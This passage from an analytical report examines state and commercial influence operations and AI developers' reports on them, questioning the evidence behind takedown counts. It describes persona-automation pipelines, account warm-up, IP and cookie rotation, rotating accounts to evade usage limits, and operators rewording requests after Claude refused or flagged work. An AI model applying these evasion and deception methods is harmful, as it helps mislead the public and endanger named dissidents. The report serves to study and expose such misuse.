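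Cross-border activity also tended to peak at different times from activity within each operation, by more than a year in seven cases. The researchers concluded that the cross-border contact was intentional, strategic, and separate from each state's internal operation.

That conclusion depends on the paper's stated assumption that every interaction between two flagged accounts was coordinated. An Iranian operator posing as an American could have retweeted the fake Tennessee Republicans without knowing they were Russian. Some of the flagged accounts also behaved much like ordinary users looking for followers. Many of the Cuban and Venezuelan accounts belonged to teams that promoted one another's members, and popular hashtags in the data included an invitation to follow back and an Indonesian phrase for a friendship night.

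Wang and colleagues also assumed that everything a flagged account had ever posted was part of the operation. Operators sometimes buy old accounts, as they may have done with the Indonesian IT accounts that later posted about Hong Kong, so some of the activity attributed to states could have come from previous owners. This could also explain why the peaks fall in different years.

The cross-border interactions are also rare, at 36,139 in total, or about three for every 10,000 tweets. Uganda accounts for five of them. The study doesn't estimate how many interactions unconnected accounts would have produced by chance, so readers can't tell whether 36,139 is a lot. Even if coordination were proven, it would show governments promoting each other's messages, which they could do without teaching each other how to build personas.

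### X and the data-centre accounts

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Around 200 of them had blamed AI data centres for high electricity prices and strain on the grid. Some posts included cartoons of data-centre owners getting rich at the public's expense, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026).

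News outlets generally treated the announcement as a takedown, but X was vague about what it had removed and when. Axios said it was unclear what action X would take, while TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reported that X had suspended the accounts that broke its rules. X also gave no details of the operators, their ties to China, their reach or what the other 199,800 accounts had posted.

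TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for the posts, using an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement. Linvill thought X had probably suspended them before they could attract followers, and he matched some of the posts to a campaign that OpenAI had reported in June. He searched for only one hashtag, so he may have missed other posts by the same operators.

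Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every study he had seen of Chinese data-centre propaganda came from a large technology company with a stake in the building boom. Elon Musk, who owns X, also runs AI businesses that need data centres. The attribution may still be correct, but Woolley's objection makes the missing evidence more important. Americans also have their own reasons to object to data centres, and 61% opposed new ones in their area in an August survey by the University of Pennsylvania.

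Twitter once handled a similar case more openly. Techlife News' *Twitter Shuts Chinese Accounts Targeting Hong Kong Protests* (2019) reported that in August 2019 the company suspended more than 200,000 accounts over a Chinese campaign against the Hong Kong protests. Newcomb's *China, Which Bans Twitter and Facebook, Is Running a Covert, Anti-Hong Kong* (2019) described the same action as at least 936 accounts and a vast spam network, so someone charting takedowns by size could use either number.

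Twitter also released data from that campaign. In October 2022, a day before Musk bought the company, it gave researchers posts from six more networks it had linked to China and Iran. DiResta recalls that 592,333 of the networks' 705,864 tweets had received no likes. She calls the August 2026 announcement X's first public takedown in years.

### Whether personas have become more lifelike

*More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a research summary by the American contractor Two Six Technologies, compares fake accounts on X that promoted Russia or China in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The company's analysts trained software to recognise accounts that shared pro-Russia or pro-China content, hid any link to either government, and either posted automatically or misrepresented who ran them. They found between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts for each country, with no major increase over the period.

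Those accounts posted half as much in 2026 as in 2024, and more slowly. More of the pro-Russia accounts went quiet for a long stretch each day, as a sleeping person would. The share of their original posts that included images more than quadrupled, and the median account used six languages, up from two.

The analysts inferred from the posts that AI produced the extra languages and some of the images, but they could not observe the tools. The typical account still received only one like, share or other engagement for every 3 to 50 posts, but about 15 pro-Russia accounts each year had tens of thousands of followers apiece.

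The findings suggest that the surviving accounts behave more like people, but not necessarily that operators have become better at imitating people. If X removes the most obviously automated accounts, those that remain will look more human even if operators change nothing. The software's average precision was 86%, so about one in seven flagged accounts did not belong in the sample, and it missed about one in six of the accounts that did belong. The analysts excluded accounts that never mention Russia, Ukraine or China, as well as disposable accounts that push a single story, so they would have missed the most carefully disguised personas and probably most of the data-centre accounts. They also did not ask readers whether the personas were convincing.

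### Why takedown counts are not a rate of spread

If a company publishes every operation it finds, the number of cases it reports equals the number of operations running multiplied by the share it detects. The figures in this table are invented.

| Operations running in a year | Detection rate | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 100 | 30% | 30 |
| 300 | 10% | 30 |
| 200 | 5% | 10 |

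If 100 operations run every year and detection improves from 10% to 30%, reported cases rise from 10 to 30 even though the number of operations has not changed. Reported cases would rise by the same amount if operations tripled and detection stayed at 10%. If operations doubled while detection fell to 5%, reported cases would stay at 10. Nobody outside the companies knows the detection rate, and the companies can only guess at it because they don't know how many operations they missed.

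Changes in reporting add to the problem. Meta's list of its publications, Meta (2026), shows threat reports in February and May 2025 and then none until December. Companies also sort cases differently. Gleicher (2020), in *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, said that Facebook routinely acted against deceptive networks that fell short of its definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour. *Unheard Voice* (2022) reports that Twitter and Meta removed overlapping sets of accounts in 2022, which Meta called coordinated inauthentic behaviour and Twitter called platform manipulation and spam. Counts of the same company's cases also differ. The *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, an outside tally, lists 24 Iranian operations up to the end of 2025, while Meta had counted 29 by 2022.

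One operator can also be counted as several cases. Meta reports that the people behind Doppelgänger have moved from a single large operation to a set of smaller campaigns, which adds entries to the record without adding an operator. Another problem is that Meta's cumulative totals can never fall. Meta had removed networks from 68 countries by December 2022 and from 81 by August 2026. It found its first network in each of the 13 additional countries during that period, but some may have had undetected networks for years.

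Shares are somewhat more reliable than counts when detection rates change. Suppose 40 of 100 operations use generated faces. If a company detects 10% of all operations, it finds four with generated faces among ten, and if it detects 30%, it finds twelve among thirty, so the share is 40% both times. But if a check for aligned eyes lets it catch half of the operations with generated faces and only 10% of the rest, it finds 20 with generated faces and 6 without, and the share rises to 77%. This bias is less likely in Meta's 2022 figure because Meta relies on behaviour to detect operations, though tips from people who had noticed the faces could still have introduced some.

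Two independent searches would give a better estimate of the total. Suppose a platform finds 20 operations in a year and university researchers find 15, including 6 of the platform's 20. The researchers found 30% of the operations known to the platform. If they found the same share of all operations, the total would be about 50. In practice, the two groups exchange tips, and both find careless operators more easily than careful ones, so their lists would overlap more than those of independent searches and the estimate would be too low.

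## AI developers' reports on governments and state media

If the firm behind the forty fake farmers writes their posts with a commercial chatbot, the chatbot's developer can see work that never reaches X, including the talking points an employee pastes in, the rejected drafts, and the request to make one farmer sound older. The employee may also paste in the monthly progress report for the energy ministry and ask for better grammar. But the developer can't see which drafts the firm posted, so its investigators have to search the web for the wording, as any outsider would.

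OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports on this kind of misuse. These reports are probably the best public source on how operators organise their work, but a much weaker source on audiences. A developer sees only the tasks that an operator gives to that developer's model, so if the operator writes its propaganda elsewhere, the developer may see little more than paperwork. That paperwork gives the operator's own account of events and is often written to please superiors.

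### The reports of 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, its first report on the subject, came out in May 2024. The operators it describes used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles in several languages, invent names and biographies for accounts, do research, debug simple code, translate, and proofread. The report covered five operations, including Doppelgänger and the long-running Chinese network Spamouflage, according to LAist. Ben Nimmo, by then at OpenAI, said that all five mixed AI output with other material. He thought AI helped with volume and translation but not with the harder problem of getting content in front of people credibly, Michigan Public (2024) reported.

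OpenAI's June 2025 report covers two Chinese operations it named Sneer Review and Uncle Spam, a Russian one named Helgoland Bite, and STORM-2035, an Iranian operation that had returned after an earlier ban. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks, including those of scammers and hackers. One of the October cases was a Chinese operation that posted about the South China Sea, mostly on X. OpenAI called it "Nine—emdash Line", after China's nine-dash line on maps of the area and the long dashes in the AI-written posts. Its operators also asked for lists of niche forums in Europe, America and Southeast Asia.

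The other October case, a Russian operation called Stop News, shows how a developer can misjudge reach. In 2024 OpenAI put it in Category Three of the Breakout Scale, largely because it seemed to have "information partnerships" with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and independent researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. A year after that rating, the operation's AI newsreader had about 1,900 followers on YouTube and about the same number on TikTok, and OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had cited or reshared the videos.

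### China

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with ties to Chinese law enforcement who asked in mid-October 2025 for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi. She was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included sending Japanese politicians fake emails from foreign residents and stirring up anger over US tariffs. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help.

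The status report included a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", in slightly unnatural Japanese. OpenAI's investigators found the hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, alongside memes that matched the report's description. Such an odd phrase is unlikely to appear by coincidence, so this is good evidence that the campaign was real. Almost nobody saw it, as its most popular YouTube video had four views and its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108.

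The same user had ChatGPT edit many other updates on what Chinese officials called "cyber special operations". The updates described 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and more than 100 tactics for silencing critics. Operators supposedly posed as US immigration officials to intimidate one dissident. OpenAI matched some of the claims to older traces. For example, the user mentioned a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", the exact name on the logo of a site that OpenAI had tied to Spamouflage in 2024.

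Such matches confirm that particular campaigns took place, but they are much weaker evidence for the headcount, which rests on one person's reports to superiors. The same person openly reported low engagement. According to one report, fewer than 150 of over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, or 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments.

None of the public posts OpenAI found in this case appeared to come from its models. The user wrote that teams in the province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, but if it is true, the company learned of a large operation only because the user asked for help with writing.

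The Data Center Bandwagon operators, by contrast, did use ChatGPT for their propaganda. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) assesses that they were likely the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They used ChatGPT to produce comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising household bills, and X accounts posted these with links to genuine news stories. The operators also posed as Chinese immigrants in America, including students, mothers and clerks, in messages meant to encourage a former Chinese police officer living in America to criticise the country. OpenAI found little engagement and no meaningful spread to wider audiences. OpenAI itself has a stake in data centres, and Woolley objected to this kind of stake in the companies behind such research.

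A second group in the June report, "Tech and Tariffs", drew cartoons about American trade policy, with instructions to show President Trump and never Xi Jinping. Its users wrote like people in China's public security system, and one called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to and rated the activity Category One. One of the group's X accounts had posted the same images of the Philippine president as accounts from "Nine—emdash Line", but OpenAI considered that too little evidence to connect the two operations.

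### Russia

Three of the influence cases in OpenAI's February 2026 report involve Russian speakers. One of them, "Fish Food", supplied posts to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and to accounts with no declared link to it. At least some of the users were likely in Russia. One prompt produced seven tweets, and six different X accounts each posted one. The most viewed tweet, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, got over 150,000 views, while the least viewed, from an account with 827, got 57. Follower count probably explains the gap better than the tweets' wording does, though six tweets is a small sample. OpenAI rated the operation at the top of Category Three. The main user also had ChatGPT edit pitches for election interference in Africa, the most expensive priced at up to $600,000 a year, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone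 had carried them out.

The operation "No Bell" wrote articles for African news sites, praising Russia and criticising the West. OpenAI traced it to a likely Russian account after a lead from Meta. Many of the articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a political scientist with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no record of him in Norwegian research databases, and his photograph matched the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. The operation's Facebook Pages had 3,000 followers at most, but OpenAI put it at the low end of Category Four because real news sites ran the articles.

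The No Bell operator also used Google's Gemini, asking ChatGPT to write image prompts for it and to alter a picture that Gemini had apparently made. The picture then became the banner of a Facebook Page about Kenya. Each developer could therefore have seen a different part of the same operation.

The third case, "Trolling Stone", had no known state sponsor. Its users defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader, and attacked the local edition of *Rolling Stone* for its coverage of him. They worked from Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and probably from Argentina and Kazakhstan. The Pakistani user was connected to a for-hire operator. Most posts got single-digit engagement, but some regional news outlets seem to have published the operation's articles, so it also rated a low Category Four.

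ChatGPT played a fairly minor part in the International Burke Institute, the fake think tank that Meta removed after a tip from OpenAI. Users who very likely worked from Russia had ChatGPT write posts and replies promoting the institute, draw logos for a dozen Telegram channels, and summarise those channels in Russian. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, including a paper on migration credited to an Australian professor of food science. The institute issued an angry rebuttal of press coverage but did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. OpenAI named no Russian agency and could not determine how the operators were related to a handful of people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences. Most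 posts had few views, but the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Three.

**Dark Clark**, a Russian operation in Latin America, is the first that OpenAI has rated Category Five. OpenAI exposed it on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign material with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But they did use it to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

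The operation's front was the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators posed as an invented woman, Mia Clark, to hire local researchers, pay their salaries and set their tasks. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and much of what they published was original work.

Other parts of the operation were cruder. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes a fake recording of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia, a supposed water company employee warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it. In Peru, the operators posed as education officials and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Moscow uses to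 portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, writes that Peruvian and Polish media ran stories about the events and that a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one.

The news stories and official denials are public, so the high rating doesn't depend on the operators' word. The claim that schools obeyed comes from the operators' reports, and OpenAI found that in some of those reports the operators exaggerated their successes or took credit for other people's work. Denials are also a slightly awkward fit for Category Five, which on Nimmo's scale requires somebody with a large following to repeat the story. A government that denies a rumour brings it to more people but doesn't endorse it.

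OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to any agency, but it noticed that the operators asked about Politology, the former Wagner influence branch, far more than about any other Russian organisation. The operators also claimed credit for stunts that others had already linked to Politology, such as an invented story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. They may well have been Politology staff, but they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their claims about these stunts might be false too.

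The link to Politology is stronger in the Central African Republic. Anthropic banned a Russian speaker there who supplied the daily output of Radio Lengo Songo, the Bangui station that Wagner founded. The user gave Claude topics and talking points, and Claude produced scripts, graphics and posts that read like local journalism. Claude also drafted a three-strike dismissal process and staff contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The user scored employees' articles and asked Claude which employees to keep. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the user gave the weighting a neutral label and continued.

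Anthropic concluded that this person was Politology's local media coordinator. All Eyes on Wagner had given Anthropic the tip and independently confirmed the identities of people in the network. In July, All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) described invoices for both chatbots tied to Artur Tevosyan, a senior Politology figure in the country. The invoices show purchases rather than use, and Anthropic doesn't name its user, so readers can't be sure that both sources concern the same person. The operation was rated Category Four because the station broadcast the material every day and local outlets carried it.

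Anthropic also banned four accounts whose users wrote material for Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova rewrote Moldovan news as Russian-language articles and spread invented claims about President Maia Sandu before the September 2025 election. A contractor wrote in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik and for a supposedly independent Telegram channel. An employee of a state-owned outlet prepared news tickers and voiceovers using material from newswires, the defence ministry and the foreign intelligence service.

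Anthropic had high confidence that the users passed this work to Russian state outlets, partly because it found identical text published. One post on Sputnik Africa's X account matched Claude's output exactly. Another match, on Telegram, had about 2,000 views. Some copy also reached live television. Anthropic couldn't tell what share of the outlets' output came from Claude. The users got their audience through their employers' existing audiences, which fits what Nimmo said about distribution in 2024.

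### Iran

The three Iranian accounts that Anthropic reported on belonged to people working in or for propaganda institutions. One user, at the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, part of the culture ministry, used Claude to help produce plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral and a nine-part portfolio of influence work abroad. The second was tied to the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, which ran a "cognitive warfare" room from a seminary in Mashhad. Dozens of activists there rewrote the security services' public reports for personas with no visible link to the services. The third user, connected to a director at the Bina Cultural Observatory, wrote messages in the voice of a Revolutionary Guards spokesperson and attributed false claims to Western research institutes such as RAND.

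The attribution is unusually specific because the users gave themselves away. They hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers, then told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. Official footers on their documents and public information about the people involved supported this. Anthropic put the activity in Category Three after finding it on channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging app, and on other platforms. Those channels may have reached mostly people who already agreed. (OpenAI's October report has another Iranian case, Bogus Bylines, which looked more like the work of a hired firm.)

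### The United Arab Emirates

One user gave Claude a persona called "Deadshot" and used a master file to give it the same mission, "to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally", in hundreds of sessions. The user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. Claude helped compile files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on UN investigators who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan.

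Most unusually, the user had Claude write UN Human Rights Council testimony for two named people to deliver as independent witnesses, with rules to ensure that neither speech mentioned the Emirates. Anthropic's report is inconsistent about whether the testimony was delivered. Its list of trends includes ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but the case study says Anthropic could not confirm whether any of the testimony reached its intended audience.

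Anthropic linked the operation to Emirati government officials with high confidence and noted that the master file named senior officials as the intended recipients. That detail alone could also mean that a contractor was hoping to impress them, and Anthropic hasn't published the rest of its evidence. It rated the operation Category Three because the operation ran on several platforms but had no confirmed effect on policy.

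### Shared working habits

The state-linked operations have some habits in common. In the table, a dash means that the developer described nothing of the kind.

| Case | Reports and staff management | Standing instructions | How the state's role was hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, "cyber special operations" | Periodic status reports | – | Fake accounts |
| China, Data Center Bandwagon | Work reports, a Facebook strategy | – | Operators posed as Americans |
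| Russia, Dark Clark | Reports to a superior, pay and hiring decisions | – | A front research centre with local staff |
| Russia, Radio Lengo Songo | Contracts, staff scores, dismissal rules | Reused templates and instructions | Russian talking points presented as local news |
| Russia, state-media desks | – | – | Claims passed through a chain of outlets |
| Iran, three institutions | Ministerial plans | Doctrine and operating manuals | Official reports reissued by personas |
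| UAE, "Deadshot" | Briefs for senior officials | One doctrine file for hundreds of sessions | Testimony in other people's names |

The resemblance could mean that these governments copied one another, or that each employs many people who write reports and who started using chatbots at about the same time. The second explanation is much more likely for the paperwork. The February report also describes a romance scam run from Cambodia, whose staff used ChatGPT to write daily reports on their victims and to track the performance of departments such as the "Reception Team". The scammers could have started doing this without learning it from the Chinese police. If any organisation with supervisors and a chatbot will end up doing it, a match between two of them is about as likely without copying as with it, which means the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

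Keeping doctrine files is a more distinctive habit, but it also has an ordinary explanation. A chatbot doesn't reliably carry instructions from one session to the next unless the user saves them somewhere, so anyone running a long campaign has reason to keep a file. Anthropic found that a Chinese hacking group, which included two undergraduates, saved its target lists and standing instructions in much the same way. Outsiders can't compare the governments' files for shared quirks because Anthropic has described them but not published them.

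Laundering is older than language models, so its appearance in every row is little evidence of how AI techniques spread. Removing signs that a machine wrote the text is a newer habit. Users in both No Bell and Trolling Stone took out long dashes, and the Bangui operator told Claude to avoid its usual formatting. Long dashes were by then a well-known clue to AI writing, so the operators could have learned this from many articles and forum posts.

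Anthropic found one fairly clear case of independent discovery, though it involved surveillance rather than influence work. Two Iranian units that shared no code or staff had each used Claude to solve the same problems with a state case-management system. They probably had the same problems because they worked for the same government and used its software.

The reports also contain some direct evidence of people passing on methods, nearly all within a single organisation or between a client and a contractor. In Trolling Stone, a Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT translate instructions for a colleague in Pakistan on how to make fake accounts look convincing. The Pakistani user separately asked for help with a set of orders that required 20 posts a day from each account. No Bell's operator pasted in a manager's corrections. A Chinese state security bureau wrote a manual for its own staff on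 its use of Claude for surveillance, and one of the influence operators that Anthropic banned was building a course to teach others the workflow.

Russia trains foreign journalists through a state programme called SputnikPro. Radio Lengo Songo traded airtime for places on it, but Anthropic doesn't say that the programme taught anyone to use AI. Neither developer has published a case in which one government's operators were shown to have got an AI technique from another's. In the closest match across borders, Russian operators used chatbots to help manage local employees in both Bangui and Latin America. If Dark Clark belongs to Politology, that would be one organisation using the same method on two continents.

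## AI developers' reports on firms, parties and political movements

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) describes an "influence-as-a-service" operator who ran more than 100 fake personas on X and Facebook, apparently for several clients at once. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns, but it could not confirm who was paying.

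The Hacker News (2025) reported that at least four campaigns with largely unrelated themes ran on the same software. Some accounts promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Others discussed energy security with Europeans, appealed to Iranians' cultural identity, supported Albanian public figures or praised development projects in Kenya.

### How a model ran the accounts

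Many operators had already used language models to write posts. This one also had Claude choose what each account should do when it came across a real person's post. The parts that Anthropic described fit together roughly like this, using one of the fake farmers from the dam campaign:

1. The operator writes a record for the farmer in JSON, a plain-text format that software can read. It contains his language and politics, the client's themes and a history of what the account has done.
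2. The software picks up a post by a real person, such as a teacher who fears that the dam will dry out the river.
3. It sends the post and the record to Claude, which chooses whether the farmer should like, share, comment on or ignore the post.
4. If the choice is to comment, Claude writes a reply in the farmer's voice and language. It can also write a prompt for an image generator and evaluate the picture that comes back.
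5. The software carries out the action and updates the record, so that the farmer's next comment is consistent with this one.

Letting the accounts ignore some posts helped disguise them, because an account that answers everything looks automated. The operator also told the accounts to respond with humour and sarcasm when anyone accused them of being bots. At a troll farm, somebody has to read the feed and make each of these decisions, whereas the staff here could concentrate on writing personas and setting each client's aims.

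### The same operator at two developers

Anthropic considered the decision-making new, but the rest of the method was at least a year old. OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) describes a cluster of about 150 accounts on X and Facebook. Their operators used OpenAI's models to write biographies, analyse other people's posts, and draft and proofread replies in many languages. The accounts often praised Azerbaijan, and some presented the Emirates as a stable place to invest. OpenAI suspected a commercial operator because the accounts covered such a range of topics.

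OpenAI cut off the operation in early June 2024. The accounts it had identified stopped posting through that summer's European, British and French elections. Some resumed in late August, and a few of their new posts looked AI-generated but had not come from OpenAI's models. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that the service Anthropic had exposed was linked to the same actor as A2Z, a connection it made by reading Anthropic's report.

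One operator lost access to one company's model and moved to another's. Someone counting published cases would find two operations at two developers and might mistake this for the technique spreading to a second operator. The move shows that a single ban has little lasting effect on a determined firm.

Other firms had used OpenAI's models. Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, used them in 2024 to produce pro-Israel content about the war in Gaza for audiences in the United States, Canada and Israel. TIME reported that Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts tied to the firm, including some that posed as African Americans or as students. Michigan Public reported that the network also posted about elections in India, which would make sense if the firm had more than one client. In June 2025 OpenAI described "High Five", a comment-spamming operation that apparently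 came from the Philippines. OpenAI also thought that Stop News, the Russian operation with the little-watched AI newsreader, looked like the work of a marketing company. *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) notes that the operation had begun making videos with other companies' tools.

### LKM's seventy newsrooms

In September 2026 Anthropic linked LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, to the network of about 70 fake news sites and more than 8,900 articles mentioned earlier. Each site had its own X account and made-up journalists. More than 250 other X accounts, many with AI-generated profile photographs, commented on the articles.

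The agency's software prompted Claude to return every article in a fixed JSON structure, already formatted for the web, with an exact character count and three or four links to other pages on the site. This consistency let the software publish the articles without an editor. The links were meant to improve the site's search ranking, so even an article that nobody read could help the agency.

Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalists' work. The operators gave one story opposite slants for different readers, added politics to stories that had none, and moved stories to distant countries without their original context.

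The operators revealed their coordination on 11 September 2025, when the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. The sites also shared hosting behind a single deployment, which investigators traced to one operator account.

Anthropic describes a network that changed its politics to suit whoever was paying, but could not confirm any customer. The best clue to one is the network's links to Congo. Its sites ran 318 articles about the country, mostly sympathetic to the government, and in the first weeks most of the fake personas following its X accounts had ties to Congo. But those articles are less than 4% of the total, so a client with an interest in Congo would explain only a small part of the network. The agency may have had other clients. It might also have been building up search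 rankings to sell later, or trying to attract clicks as the Veles entrepreneurs did in 2016.

### BBS and the Malaysian constituencies

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to a platform for manipulating elections, primarily in Malaysia. It presented the product as a defence against disinformation, although its documentation advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

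The company's developers built much of the platform with Claude. The platform combined census data, election results and millions of voter records to target each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies with messages about race, religion and royalty. It also controlled about 1,000 fake X accounts. The software "warmed up" each account by making it behave like an ordinary user for a while before it joined a campaign. It also regularly changed the cookies and internet addresses that could have linked the accounts to one another.

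A fake news site called Malaysia Pulse supplied material for the influence operation. Claude wrote several versions of genuine Malaysian news reports, which the site published under invented names. The site also republished articles from Russian and Chinese state outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua, without crediting them. Anthropic doesn't report any arrangement with those outlets, and the site may have used their articles simply because they were free.

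The operators also produced intelligence dossiers with invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation and refused to continue. The operators then negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same goal.

Users of the platform could set the number of artificial views for each politician. Someone requested a million for the sitting prime minister, though this doesn't show that he or his staff knew about it. BBS also pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it got one.

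### What a client acquires

Anthropic notes that clients of such firms get deniability and an ability they could not or did not want to build themselves. How far the technique spreads depends on what the firm sells. If a mining company pays an agency like LKM for articles, the agency's staff still run the sites, so the company becomes a sponsor but not an operator and learns little about running fake newsrooms. If it instead buys a login to a platform like BBS's, its own employees can run the accounts, and the technique has spread to a new operator.

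No report documents that second kind of purchase from start to finish. BBS had a product and a sales pitch, but Anthropic names no customer who used it. The 2025 service is better evidence of a vendor with several clients, because at least four campaigns with unrelated politics shared one system. But Anthropic inferred the clients from what the accounts posted, and the operator ran the accounts for them.

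### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operation that OpenAI named Bogus Bylines also resembled work for hire, but it pitched its stories to editors instead of building its own outlets. The operators invented at least seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to draft pitches for them. Johnson reported that they placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. The first appeared in July 2025 and the most recent in October 2026, the month OpenAI exposed the operation.

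The placements varied in value. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) mentions NBC News's finding that Middle East Monitor, a British site, had published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, a sign that its editors found the writing acceptable. Another persona posted on Daily Kos, an American site, but in a community section where anyone can publish without staff review, which is little different from posting on social media.

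Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher who had checked X's data-centre accounts, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with such writing a few years ago. Goldstein and colleagues had predicted this kind of help. Antoniuk reported that OpenAI itself said the operation closely resembled those from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier.

The "for hire" label is based on that resemblance. OpenAI found Persian prompts, apparent Iranian origins and internal reports written with ChatGPT, but it could not identify the operators or a client. Government staff also write internal reports, so this case is weaker evidence about the influence industry than the LKM and BBS cases, in which investigators named a company.

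### One operator's news factory in Bangladesh

Political operators can also do the work themselves. One person in Gaibandha, a district in northern Bangladesh, ran the pro-Awami League operation, rotating among 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection.

A program called "fake_news_3.py" repeatedly sent Claude the same request for 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts, all in Bengali. Anthropic found at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts in total, which corresponds to about 100 requests. Claude could not make images, so the operator probably used the prompts with another company's model. The material then moved through cloud folders and became audio and video, and a second program scheduled the videos for YouTube weeks or months in advance.

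The stories accused the party's opponents of being foreign agents or of planning Taliban-style rule. According to the operator's notes, the stories were meant for rural party supporters with limited literacy and had to be simple "so even village people understand". Another note reads "no one knows the news is fake".

The operator needed no teacher or vendor for any of this. Calling a model from a program, storing files in shared folders and scheduling uploads are routine tasks for a hobbyist programmer, and a chatbot can explain them to anyone else. The case illustrates the newcomers that Goldstein and colleagues expected, although nobody knows whether this operator had spread political rumours by hand before.

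### The exiles' shared agent

People tied to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK) used a more elaborate system, a shared AI agent. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, send messages and carry out long tasks. At least four of these people worked for media outlets of the group's political wing, the National Council of Resistance of Iran.

To impersonate the activist mentioned earlier, the operators cloned his Telegram account, told the agent that it was now him, and had it read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style. The agent then discussed politics with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not know the account was AI-assisted. The operators also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, and sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

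The agent collected information from over 500 social media channels and helped sort people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. This was meant to help the operators adjust their messages, but a file linking named dissidents to their arrest records would endanger them if the Iranian authorities obtained it.

In public, the operation used animated avatars, styled as average Iranians with Persian voices, to promote the ten-point plan of the council's president, Maryam Rajavi. Networks of Instagram accounts presented themselves as neutral news outlets and at first avoided naming the Mojahedin. The operators replaced the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the group's own version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom".

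The users' accounts shared no infrastructure and were not visibly coordinated, yet every workspace used the same methods. Anthropic also found references to the group's leadership, as well as a committee that approved content. It judged central direction likely but could not verify how much control the leadership had. The operators repeatedly used the phrase "per our contract", so some may have been paid contractors, whether or not they were also committed members.

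### From shoes to ministers in Kenya

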